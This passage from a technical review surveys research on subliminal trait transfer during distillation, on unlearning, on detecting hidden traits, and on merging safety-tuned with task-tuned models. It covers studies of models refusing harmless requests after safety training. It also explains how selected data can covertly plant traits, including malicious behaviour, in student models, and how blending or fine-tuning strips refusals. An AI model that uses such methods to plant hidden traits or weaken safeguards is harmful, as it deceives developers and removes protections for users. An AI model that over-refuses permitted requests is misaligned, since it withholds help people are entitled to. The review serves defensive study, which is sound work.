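The first explanation is that some tokens are entangled, meaning that a model can't make one more probable without affecting the other. Zur and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and Nief and colleagues summarise the idea. A language model scores every token $t$ by multiplying its final activations $h$ by a vector $u_t$ for that token. If a preference for owls adds $c\,u_{\text{owl}}$ to the activations, the score of any other token changes by

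$$\Delta z_t = c\,(u_t \cdot u_{\text{owl}}).$$

The vocabulary contains far more tokens than $h$ has entries, so these vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Making "owl" more likely therefore also makes certain numbers more likely. On this account, a student that learns to write those numbers becomes more likely to write "owl".

However, students still acquired the trait when Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled tokens out of the training data, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Token entanglement also doesn't easily explain why a student that loves cats doesn't name the cat when asked for its *least* favourite animal.

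Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a number list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. When the researchers excluded these tokens from the training loss, the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence about where the signal lies in the data, but it doesn't explain how training on those tokens gives the student the teacher's preference, such as a liking for owls.

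The steering-vector account tries to fill that gap. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as they do with the refusal direction. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activations and $h_S$ the student's. The researchers computed

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x[h_0(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)],$$

$$v_S = \mathbb{E}_x[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)].$$

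The first vector is the change that the teacher's instruction makes, and the second is the change that training makes in the student. The two became closely aligned as training went on.

When the researchers removed $v_T$ while the teacher wrote its numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. A teacher steered with $v_T$ but given no instruction passed the trait on. Adding $v_S$ to the original model produced the preference without any training, and resetting the student's activations along $v_S$ removed more than half of it. So $v_S$ explains much, but not all, of the effect in Qwen.

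This account also predicts which traits will pass to students. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired preferences for those whose steering vectors most shifted the original model's preferences (correlation 0.75). Neither steering nor training had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Peacocks were a partial exception, since steering worked well but students acquired the preference only when trained for ten passes through the data instead of two. Under full fine-tuning, students still learned steering vectors, but less strongly and less consistently, which may be why no preference was visible.

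Liu and colleagues describe how such a change could build up. They score each response $r$ by how much more likely the teacher's instruction makes it:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

The teacher draws its responses from the first distribution, so the average of $G$ is the KL divergence between the two, which can't be negative. Individual responses can have negative scores, but on average the data favour the trait. If the student starts from the same weights, it gives the responses the same scores, and small updates in the same direction can add up.

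The measurements are better evidence for an effect that builds up over many examples than for a strong effect from any one example. In Qwen and Llama, the correlation between an example's score and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. The researchers then sorted the data into ten groups by score and trained one student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's movement along the trait direction was 0.77 to 0.85.

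These explanations are mostly compatible. Divergence tokens locate the signal, the steering vector describes what the student learns from it, and drift describes how the learning accumulates. The entangled-token explanation has the weakest support. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several measures with actual transfer among 30 colours, cities, animals or trees in Qwen. Depending on the setting, transfer correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 with how well the teacher's vector steered the original model, and at −0.13 to 0.44 with two measures based on entangled tokens.

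Their results also show that a trait can seem not to transfer when a related one has. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, the largest relative gain went to something other than the teacher's trait, often in the same group. Testing only for the exact trait can therefore miss part of what the student learned.

### Numbers rarely cross model families

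The theorem about shared starting weights gives no reason to expect transfer between unrelated models, and most experiments with number sequences find little. Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B under conditions meant to encourage transfer. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 with the highest $G$, computed from the student's own probabilities. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the owl, followed by the percentage that were malicious.

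| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 / 45.2 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Llama | 1.0 / 0.4 | 6.8 / 0.8 | 1.5 / 0.4 |
| Gemma | 2.1 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 29.3 / 8.2 |

Before training, Qwen named the owl 1.1% of the time and Llama 1.0%, so transfer to those two from other families was tiny or absent. The results are even clearer for Qwen's malicious answers, which it gave 45.2% of the time with a Qwen teacher and at most 0.4% with any other. We can learn little from Llama's malicious answers, because it hardly picked up the behaviour even from its own copy.

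The students seemed to detect the other models' signals at first. In five of the six cross-family pairings for owls, the selected sequences had a higher average score at the start of training than in the same-model case. But the students' movement towards the trait did not last. A plausible reason is that the two models represent the trait differently, so the updates stop pointing the same way as training continues.

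*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen teacher with that trait. Steering should have helped if both models' preferences left the same traces in numbers. This result fits the failure of number lists to transfer traits between model families, but the evidence for this pair is indirect because the researchers did not train OLMo students on Qwen's numbers.

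### Words can cross

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues found in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that natural language can carry a trait between different architectures, according to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that numbers usually fail to do this because unrelated models don't represent number sequences in the same way.

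Their method, logit-linear selection, does not require the teacher to write anything. It starts with existing preference data, where each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. A teacher scores every pair with and without a hidden instruction $s$, and the researchers compute

$$w = \log\frac{p_T(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p_T(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p_T(y^+ \mid x)}{p_T(y^- \mid x)}.$$

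A high $w$ means that the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. After adjusting for length, the researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train the student on them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that students trained with DPO on these pairs acquire more of the chosen trait than students trained on randomly selected pairs, and notes that the effects appear in different student models.

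An apparently ordinary answer might be slightly warmer, blunter or more fearful than its alternative. Any capable model would process those differences in much the same way, and their effect can build up over thousands of examples. So this is probably a different process from the one in the number experiments. It may be closer to ordinary learning from tone, with too weak a signal in each example for a filter to detect.

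*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned open models on answers that models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing any answers that mentioned a model or company. The students often started to identify themselves as GPT or Claude. Pretrained models have presumably seen many conversations with both, so a student that learns to write like Claude may simply infer the matching name.

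In *Imprinting* and *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the students from a different model family than their teacher also learned from written answers. Liu and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues' agents as another case of transfer between families. Using an unrelated teacher therefore protects well against signals in numbers, but much less against attitudes in the teacher's prose.

### A finance model with a censored teacher

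Many American companies want to distil cheap Chinese models but worry about inheriting their political censorship. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested this risk by using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on finance. CTGT then checked whether the student had also learned to avoid subjects that are sensitive in China.

Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, described the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* on Hacker News. The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about a Chinese subject and the other about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores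 for Chinese and other subjects differed by 45.45 points. Distillation changed this gap by no more than one point in any student model.

Commenters objected that the result was inevitable because the training data covered only finance, with no politically sensitive questions. Gorlla and another commenter replied that this was deliberate, since only unrelated data could test for hidden transfer. A student trained on DeepSeek's political answers could have copied them directly.

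The reply is fair, but the test was still easy to pass. Teacher and student came from different families, so the number experiments already suggested that little would transfer. The training set was also tiny. One commenter quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 176 on-policy examples and 181 supervised answers, while Cloud and colleagues trained their students on 10,000 sequences for ten epochs. CTGT did not run the same procedure on a student that shared DeepSeek's base, which would have shown whether the procedure could detect hidden transfer at all. Gorlla said the company planned to try a Chinese base model next.

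The result supports the narrow claim that a small set of finance examples from DeepSeek did not make this OpenAI model censor political answers. It doesn't establish the broader claim in the post's title, because distillation data can also include the teacher's political answers. *R1dacted* explored that more direct way to transfer censorship.

GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship, and its answers changed little, so CTGT did not strip anything away. The result therefore doesn't support the further suggestion in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* that if censorship is so easy to remove, other guardrails must be too. Semafor also notes that CTGT tested only one pairing and did not look at general safety refusals.

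### Distilling a model after unlearning

A student with fresh weights can also fail to inherit a capability that its teacher has but no longer shows. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove a capability, such as knowledge of how to make weapons. It usually only hides the capability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the unlearned model into a randomly initialised student makes the capability much harder to bring back.

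The researchers first showed why good surface behaviour isn't enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. A third model, which started from random weights, learned to match the oracle in the same way.

The researchers then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps. The originally bilingual model recovered it quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. The same thing happened with models that had learned all four arithmetic operations and were supposed to lose multiplication and division.

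Real developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers made with three standard unlearning methods. Every distilled student relearned the capability more slowly than its teacher, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained without the data. Distillation helped least when unlearning had damaged the teacher's other skills.

These unlearned teachers still had the suppressed knowledge in their weights, but little of it reached students that started from random weights. This fits the broader pattern that hidden transfer needs a teacher and student with related starting points, although the study wasn't designed to test that. The bilingual model relearned quickly simply because it had already learned Korean itself.

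Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ and repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to replace. A larger $\alpha$ makes the removal more durable but the repair slower. In the language and arithmetic tests, the strongest version was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

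On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO also slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%. The researchers blame this partly on too little repair training, which used data equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. They tested knowledge and skills, not refusals. Still, a developer who already plans to distil into fresh weights has a good reason to unlearn dangerous knowledge first.

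### Ten generations of students

A hidden trait has to transfer again each time a student becomes the next teacher. Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten such steps. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the lists that passed a filter. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next. Every generation started from the same original weights, so the trait could pass only through the numbers.

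The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original Qwen model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. Most of the loss came at the first step. If every step had kept only 55.6% of the previous rate, the rate after ten steps would have been about 0.3%.

The reason later steps lose so little is uncertain. The first teacher learned from text about owls and every later one learned from numbers, so the kind of training changed only once. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears or settles at a low level. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Roe and colleagues in which models were trained repeatedly on ordinary text. Most of the seven traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse.

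The three chains are not typical, because the researchers chose two of the starting teachers partly for how many usable number lists they wrote. Eight teachers that differed only in random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In one chain where almost no lists passed, the preference disappeared.

The result here also depended on the prompt. With Qwen's default system prompt removed, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, though the original teachers still did in 75% to 87% of answers. Yet the students' activations were displaced in the teachers' direction. When Vo and colleagues added a student's displacement to the original Qwen, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers without the system prompt. Using a control student's displacement instead produced no mentions of owls. So the students still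 carried something that could produce the preference, even when their answers didn't show it.

### Finding a trait without knowing its name

Developers can use most defences, such as masking divergence tokens, removing a steering vector or penalising drift, only if they can first describe the trait or reproduce it in a teacher. Vo and colleagues' probe had the same limitation because they built it from teachers they knew preferred owls.

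Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to avoid this by comparing several students. One teacher writes datasets for different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the base model. The skills in the resulting weight changes should vary from task to task, while a hidden trait should appear in all of them to a similar degree. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between tasks, the estimate of the trait is proportional to

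$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions that vary most. The developer can then exaggerate $\hat{u}$ in a model and see which topics start to appear in its output, or remove $\hat{u}$ from the student. In tests with animal preferences, the method, STIFLE, identified the preferred animals without being given their names and suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of skill.

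*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a different approach, SALVE, which searches for a written prompt that reflects the trait in a dataset. SALVE recovered such prompts from the preference pairs that can affect unrelated models. Methods that depend on shared weights may be less useful for these pairs.

STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks and doesn't help with them. A liking for owls probably meets both conditions, but a habit of taking reckless shortcuts might not, because it could help a student model finish some of the tasks.

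## Does merging a safety-tuned model with a task-tuned model keep both?

Merging often keeps both, provided the two models share a base model. In most experiments on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, merging gave the specialised model most of the refusals it had lost or never had. The loss of skill ranged from almost nothing in medicine and finance to about 30 points on a mathematics test.

### Adding an alignment vector to a specialist model

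Suppose a developer trains a pretrained model further on medical text. The result knows more medicine but has had no safety training. Whoever released the pretrained model has usually released a chat version too, and that version does refuse harmful requests. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, merge the two with a method called MergeAlign. They compute a domain vector (specialist weights minus base weights) and an alignment vector (chat weights minus base weights), then add both to the base:

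$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{align}}.$$

This is task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$. Smaller weights on the two vectors gave worse results.

The base model was Llama 3 8B, and the alignment vector came from Meta's chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two specialists were existing medical and financial models. The researchers measured safety on 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers (the red-team set) and 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails. They used classifier models to judge the answers. Skill is the average score on five tests per field. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

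| Model | Medicine: safe, red-team | Medicine: safe, BeaverTails | Medicine: skill | Finance: safe, red-team | Finance: safe, BeaverTails | Finance: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 98.78 | 99.30 | 58.07 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 70.84 |
| Specialist | 29.74 | 67.80 | 61.37 | 52.95 | 79.70 | 74.47 |
| Specialist after preference training | 45.82 | 81.46 | 59.75 | 49.62 | 83.74 | 74.14 |
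| SLERP merge | 92.26 | 95.46 | 62.20 | 92.41 | 96.25 | 73.24 |
| MergeAlign | 98.33 | 99.67 | 61.33 | 97.87 | 99.70 | 74.07 |

The MergeAlign models were about as safe as the chat model, and their skill scores fell by less than half a point on average. For example, when asked how to make a walkway slippery, the specialist model listed methods, while the merged model warned that people could fall.

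Some individual scores changed more than the averages. In finance, the merged model's score for answering questions about company reports fell from 74.42 to 67.58, and its score for picking out names fell from 63.56 to 58.19. Its score for judging the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.56 to 74.32. All three scores moved toward the chat model's. A developer who cares about a particular task should therefore test the merged model on that task.

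The comparison with preference training makes merging look better than it should, because Thakkar and colleagues trained the specialists with LoRA on only 7,000 preference examples, whereas the alignment vector contains all of Meta's post-training. Training all of the medical model's weights raised its BeaverTails score to 89.55% but lowered its skill to 58.58%. Unsurprisingly, merging in Meta's safety training worked better than a small training run, and merging took three or four minutes on one GPU.

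MergeAlign did not work for every specialist. With Qwen2.5-7B models, it made the coding specialist safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made the mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

### Moving a fine-tuned model back towards its original

Many developers start from a chat model instead, and fine-tuning then erodes the refusals it already had. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from:

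$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}).$$

The right-hand form shows that the merge keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of what fine-tuning changed. This helps if a partial change is enough for the new skill but does little damage to the refusals.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on harmless data for four tasks. Each cell below gives results for the original, fine-tuned and merged models, in that order.

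| Task | Task score | ASR on AdvBench (%) | ASR on HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 → 0.68 → 0.69 | 0 → 4.25 → 0.64 | 1.22 → 14.80 → 6.38 |
| Medical advice | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 | 0 → 30.06 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 38.85 → 4.06 |
| Writing code | 0.72 → 0.74 → 0.75 | 0 → 2.25 → 0.71 | 1.22 → 11.67 → 4.27 |
| Using tools | 0.93 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 0 → 0.83 → 0.77 | 1.22 → 3.45 → 2.44 |

The merged models kept the whole gain in skill but did not regain all their safety. Their attack success rate on HEx-PHI was still two to five times the original rate. The scores for medical advice and tool use are rough, because they only measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer.

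Raising $\lambda$, the weight given to the task-tuned model, improved the task score but also raised the attack success rate. The best balance was at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 to 0.6. Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by task score alone, so a developer with no safety data could do the same.

The researchers also tried three more elaborate merging rules on the medical task. SLERP and DARE did much worse than plain averaging, with ASRs on HEx-PHI of 24.27% and 23.41%. Model Stock, which merges three fine-tuned copies with the original, had the lowest ASR, 2.13%, but kept less of the gain in skill (a task score of 0.55). The SLERP result is puzzling because SLERP should give nearly the same weights as plain averaging here. A LoRA-tuned model is very close to its original, so the angle $\phi$ between them is tiny and $\sin(\lambda\phi)/\sin\phi$ is almost exactly $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$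 could account for some of the gap, but the researchers also found that ASR rose faster with $\lambda$ under SLERP, which we wouldn't expect from the formula. These results therefore don't support strong conclusions about SLERP.

The method also worked on two other models, where fine-tuning had done less harm. On HEx-PHI, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 9.79% after fine-tuning to 1.92% after merging, below its original 5.85%. Gemma-2B went from 7.03% to 4.60%, still above its original 3.04%.

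### Moving a chat model towards its pretrained base

The same kind of interpolation can remove safety if the other model never had any. Chat training tends to damage a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. To improve calibration, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended chat models with their pretrained versions. Some blends were both better calibrated and more accurate than the chat model.

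The researchers also ran two safety-related tests on each blend: ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, and WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

| Weight on the chat model | Gemma 3 12B: ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
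| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

WMDP measures a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. That knowledge comes from pretraining, and chat training leaves most of it in place. The two merged models have about the same amount of it, so the score stays nearly flat as the blend changes. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful statements about minority groups, which depends much more on chat training, and only one of the two models has had that training. Neither test counts refusals, so a model could answer every WMDP question correctly and still refuse to help anyone build a weapon.

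The ToxiGen scores fall quickly. With just 10% of the pretrained model mixed in, Gemma lost 28 of the 43 points that separate its two versions, while its instruction-following score fell only from 77.08 to 76.16. Once the pretrained model makes up at least half the mix, the ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3. This looks more like the model is giving the same answer to every item on a classification test than gradually becoming more toxic. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic generation, but its creators designed it to detect hate speech, so part of the fall may be a lost ability to label hate speech.

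The pretrained Gemma scored only 19.41 for following instructions, so it would be far less useful to someone with a harmful request than a blend that scores 76.16 and has lost much of the chat model's caution. This makes it unconvincing to argue, as the researchers do, that blending adds no new risk because the pretrained model is already public and no blend is less safe than it.

MergeAlign avoids this problem by adding the alignment vector at full strength, where a blend with the pretrained model shrinks it.

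### Merging only the layers that drifted

Averaging whole models also dilutes fine-tuning changes that did no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to leave those alone.

1. They fine-tune a chat model on the task with LoRA, which gives a change $\Delta W_f$ for each weight matrix.
2. They fine-tune a second copy on up to 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, which gives a change $\Delta W_s$.
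3. For each matrix, they compute what the original alignment training changed, $V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and from it a projection $C = VV^\top / \|V\|_F$.
4. They compare the task change with its projection:

$$\rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f).$$

5. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, they replace the task change with $\alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$. Otherwise they keep it as it is.

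Multiplying by $C$ magnifies the parts of a change that lie along directions alignment training altered strongly, and removes the parts along directions it left unchanged. A low $\rho$ therefore means fine-tuning moved the matrix in directions that alignment training changed little.

Djuhera and colleagues also describe a low $\rho$ as a sign that a change opposes the safety direction, but the formula can't detect that. The inner product behind the cosine is

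$$\langle \Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f\rangle = \frac{\|V^\top \Delta W_f\|_F^2}{\|V\|_F} \ge 0,$$

and it has the same value for $\Delta W_f$ and $-\Delta W_f$. A change that exactly undid the alignment training would get the same score as one that repeated it. The test must work for some other reason, perhaps because ordinary fine-tuning rarely reverses alignment so directly.

Merging does seem to keep both. Four chat models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, then tested on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. Each cell gives maths accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent. The last three columns show remedies: averaging with the original chat model, adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data, and SafeMERGE.

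| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaged with original | Safety data added | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.67 / 5.0 | 27.37 / 27.8 | 25.90 / 9.5 | 26.00 / 7.5 | 26.96 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.80 / 11.3 | 78.24 / 28.3 | 77.10 / 13.5 | 77.40 / 12.5 | 78.50 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 58.38 / 18.2 | 70.13 / 25.3 | 69.30 / 17.4 | 72.69 / 13.7 | 72.90 / 8.2 |
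| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.60 / 14.2 | 77.00 / 22.1 | 65.70 / 17.7 | 77.80 / 12.5 | 78.40 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all the skill or slightly improved it. It had the lowest ASR of the three remedies for every model except Llama 2, where it tied with added safety data. Results for medical questions were similar. Accuracy was at most 0.4 points below the fine-tuned model's, and ASR was between 8.1% and 11.1%.

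Three of the four merged models were safer than the chat models they started from. The extra safety must come from the second copy's training, so SafeMERGE adds new safety behaviour as well as restoring the old. Unlike plain averaging, it also needs safety data.

The researchers chose $\tau$ and $\alpha$ using the same tests they report, although a check on held-out data for Llama 3.1 gave about the same threshold. At the chosen settings, SafeMERGE replaced 28 of the 64 matrices LoRA changed in Llama 2, and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Using TIES for the replacement step mostly failed. For Qwen2.5, it left accuracy at 56.7% and ASR at 15.5%, both close to the original model's, so it undid most of the mathematics training.

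The results in the averaging column are worse than those Farn and colleagues reported. For Qwen2.5, averaging kept only half the gain in mathematics and left ASR above the original model's. But the SafeMERGE paper writes the averaging rule without the factor $(1-\lambda)$, so it may not have implemented the method faithfully. Gains in mathematics may also be harder to keep, as they were for MergeAlign.

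### Keeping safety and skill in separate weights

LED-Merging, from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, picks individual weights instead of whole matrices. For each task, including safety, it scores every weight by

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\theta \odot \nabla L(x)|,$$

which is large when small proportional changes to that weight would alter the loss a lot. The method locates the top-scoring weights in the base and the fine-tuned model, and elects those that rank highly in both. It then drops any weight that more than one task has elected, so that the tasks don't compete for it, and adds what remains of each task vector to the base.

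The merged models had low attack success rates (ASR), but merging sharply reduced mathematics performance. Ma and colleagues merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 21.5% on HarmBench, with a mathematics model at 42.0%. The merged model had an ASR of 21.0% but scored only 49.89% on GSM8K, compared with 81.05% and 79.00% for the two original models. Most of this loss comes from merging these particular models rather than from their method, since ordinary task arithmetic reached only 54.59%, with an ASR of 26.5%. Coding performance fell less. A merge with a coding model reduced ASR from the coding model's 61.25% to 14.75%, while the score on one coding test fell from 42.68% to 37.80%.

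With Mistral 7B, LED-Merging kept almost none of the new skill. The merged model scored 50.34% on GSM8K, barely above the chat model's 50.19% before merging. The merged model's ASR was 16%, far below its parents' 54.75% and 46.0%, so it can't simply have inherited its safety from them. Some of the drop may reflect a less capable model. When the researchers skipped the step that drops shared weights, the GSM8K score rose to 72.93% and ASR to 63%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that the method preserves 95% of utility.

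Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, find the merged weights by optimisation. They start near a chat model and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{geo}} + \lambda_{\text{align}} L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{bud}} L_{\text{bud}}.$$

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists, measuring distance by how much a change in the weights affects the model's output probabilities. The second penalises movement along directions that matter for alignment, and the third sets a soft limit on the total loss of alignment. Across five model families, the researchers report better alignment scores, with instruction-following and reasoning at least as good as the best specialist's. The method optimises one of those alignment scores, which measures how cleanly aligned and misaligned behaviour separate in the activations, so the improvements in toxicity and in a judge model's ratings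 are better evidence.

### Merging models or mixing the data

A developer who has both safety data and task data could train one model on the mixture instead of merging two. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these approaches in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, using Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, in six languages. They trained one model on general data, one on safety data and one on a mixture with 15% safety data, then merged the first two using four methods. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO.

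The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers relative to Aya 23, followed by how often GPT-4 preferred that model's ordinary answers to Aya 23's. Both are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 | 68.2 / 75.0 |
| 15% mixture | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 / 72.6 | 57.8 / 78.0 |
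| TIES merge | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues report that merging beat mixing by up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, but these gains come from different merges, and each did worse than the mixture on the other measure. SLERP was the only merging rule that beat the mixture on both measures under both kinds of training. Its gains were 1.6 and 3.1 points for safety and 5.2 and 7.0 points for general answers.

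The mixture was also a weak baseline. Under DPO, the model trained on safety data alone beat it on both measures. The researchers tried many merging ratios but compared the merges with only one mixing ratio.

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, tested mixing more fairly by trying five amounts of new data, and they also measured over-refusal. They started with a general assistant made from Llama 2 7B, with refusals removed from its training data, and wanted to add safety, coding and the ability to read scientific papers. The table compares three ways to add all three. Scores are out of 100, and a high score in the last column means the model answers harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

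| Method | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the new data | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining on old and new data mixed | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merging separately trained models | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

Merging gave the most usable assistant here, because the other two models refused most of the harmless requests. But the merged model was less safe than the other two, improved less than half as much in coding and didn't improve in science. When only safety was added, merging and retraining improved safety almost equally, and merging took about 4% as many training steps.

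The safety data contained only harmful prompts paired with refusals, so any model trained directly on it is likely to over-refuse. Morrison and colleagues might have seen a smaller gap if they had added harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

Later comparisons still favour merging, though by small margins. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their merging method, which filters out noisy weight changes, beat data mixing by 2% to 5% and earlier merging methods by 1% to 3%. In the SafeMERGE experiments, adding safety data to the fine-tuning set was the strongest alternative to SafeMERGE and clearly beat plain averaging with the original model. So the choice of merging method can matter more than the choice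 between merging models and mixing data.

### What the studies did not test

The most serious gap is the lack of testing for over-refusal. None of the main results for MergeAlign, averaging with the original, SafeMERGE or LED-Merging include a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, even though Morrison and colleagues' results show how much a low ASR can conceal. A medical model might start refusing questions about overdoses, for example, and still do well on exam-style medical tests.

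The safety tests also used fixed lists of requests. Djuhera and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks, and Ma and colleagues warn that attackers could target the weights their method separates. The safety-tuned partner was usually a well-aligned chat model, so the results provide little evidence about merges with an unsafe model.

These researchers also did not fine-tune their merged models again to see whether the refusals would last. Shang and colleagues tested this in their distilled students by fine-tuning them for a single pass through a set of mathematics problems, and the same test on merged models would take little compute.

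The largest model in these safety tests had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy gains from blending grew with model size, up to 27 billion parameters, but they tested safety only on the 7- and 12-billion-parameter models.

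## Why do some merges lose the safety training or the skill?

Fine-tuning changes some models' weights much more than others', and a merge can keep the larger change and lose the smaller one. A small TIES merge shows how. Suppose that refusal training and skill training changed the same five weights by

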